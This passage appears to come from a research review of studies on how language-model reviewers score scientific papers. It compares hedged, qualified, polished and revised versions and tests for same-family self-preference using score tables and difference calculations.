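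Better readability probably does not explain the higher scores. Both model reviewers rated the revised paragraphs as clearer, but four human readers, a very small sample, found GPT-6 Astra's revisions harder to read than its polished versions, at 5.05 against 5.75 on a seven-point scale. They also thought the authors sounded less certain in the revisions. All four still answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions.

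### Why do hedges lower scores and qualifications raise them?

The two studies seem to conflict. Expressing less certainty lowered scores in one and raised them in the other, and a Claude Sonnet model was among the most responsive reviewers in both.

The hedges and qualifications were different, though. The hedged papers used words such as "appears" and "plausibly" in many kinds of statement, including descriptions of what the researchers did. Most of the qualifications named something the results did not establish. A reviewer could read the hedges as a sign of weak work and the qualifications as a sign of rigour. In the second study, GPT-6 Astra's revised paragraphs drew more complaints about excessive caution than its polished ones, but even the reviews with this complaint gave higher scores than the polished versions usually received.

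The tasks also differed. Macharla Vasu's reviewers read whole papers, while Liao's read single paragraphs and were told to assume that the numbers were correct and the rest of the paper competent. Nobody has tested both kinds of caution on the same papers with the same reviewers. Baumann and colleagues' rewrites added both hedging and emphatic words, so they don't show the effect of hedging alone.

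### A family premium or a more responsive reviewer?

In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. They consider this consistent with self-preference. But GPT models wrote all the rewrites, so the difference between the reviewers' average increases contains two things:

$$\text{GPT's increase} - \text{Claude's increase} = \text{difference in responsiveness} + \text{same-family premium}$$

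We can't separate these without rewrites by Claude. But GPT-5.1 raised its scores more for GPT-5.4's rewrites than for its own, which suggests that any extra preference for its own text was smaller than the difference between the two rewriting models.

Liao and colleagues' study included a Claude model as a writer and another as a reviewer. These are the average overall scores, with "revised" meaning the versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns:

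| Writer | Claude Sonnet 5, polished | Claude Sonnet 5, revised | DeepSeek, polished | DeepSeek, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.77 | 6.20 | 6.67 | 7.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.87 | 5.89 | 6.62 | 7.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.86 | 6.47 | 6.76 | 7.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.85 | 5.56 | 6.72 | 7.40 |

If Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own family, it should have scored Claude Opus 5.5's text higher, relative to the GPT models' average, than DeepSeek did. For the polished paragraphs, the double subtraction gives

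$$(4.85 - 4.83) - (6.72 - 6.68) = -0.02$$

For the revised paragraphs it gives −0.37. This second figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra added the most qualifications and Claude Sonnet 5 responded to qualifications more strongly than DeepSeek did. Still, neither figure suggests a preference for Claude's text. The polished paragraphs are also a weak test, since polishing may leave few traces of the model that did it.

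Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the human originals in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study above all four versions by Claude Opus 5. The missing references to appendices could explain that, and the rewrites kept most of the human authors' sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did react strongly to hedging, so Claude reviewers are not generally insensitive to wording. Which reviewer responds most seems to depend on what the rewriting changes.

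### Which explanations fit?

Rewarded features explain these results best. Recognition can't explain why Claude raised its scores for papers that GPT models had rewritten, unless Claude mistook them for its own. Neither recognition nor a general preference for machine prose easily explains why all six reviewers preferred confident versions to hedged ones when Claude Opus 5 wrote both. The rewarded features seem to be signs of confidence and rigour more than smooth prose. None of the three studies compared reviewers before and after preference training, so they don't show where the preference came from.

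Familiarity could still explain the results, because none of these studies measured how predictable the versions were to the reviewers. A paper with nine times the usual number of hedges may be harder to predict. There is weak evidence against this explanation, since the non-native versions' narrower vocabulary probably made them easier to predict, yet they gained no advantage over the native-like versions.

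Researchers could measure each version's perplexity directly for Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7, whose weights are public. If familiarity is the cause, the version with lower perplexity should tend to score higher even when both versions contain the same number of hedges. Macharla Vasu and colleagues plan to publish all their rewrites and reviews, so a first check would need no new reviews.
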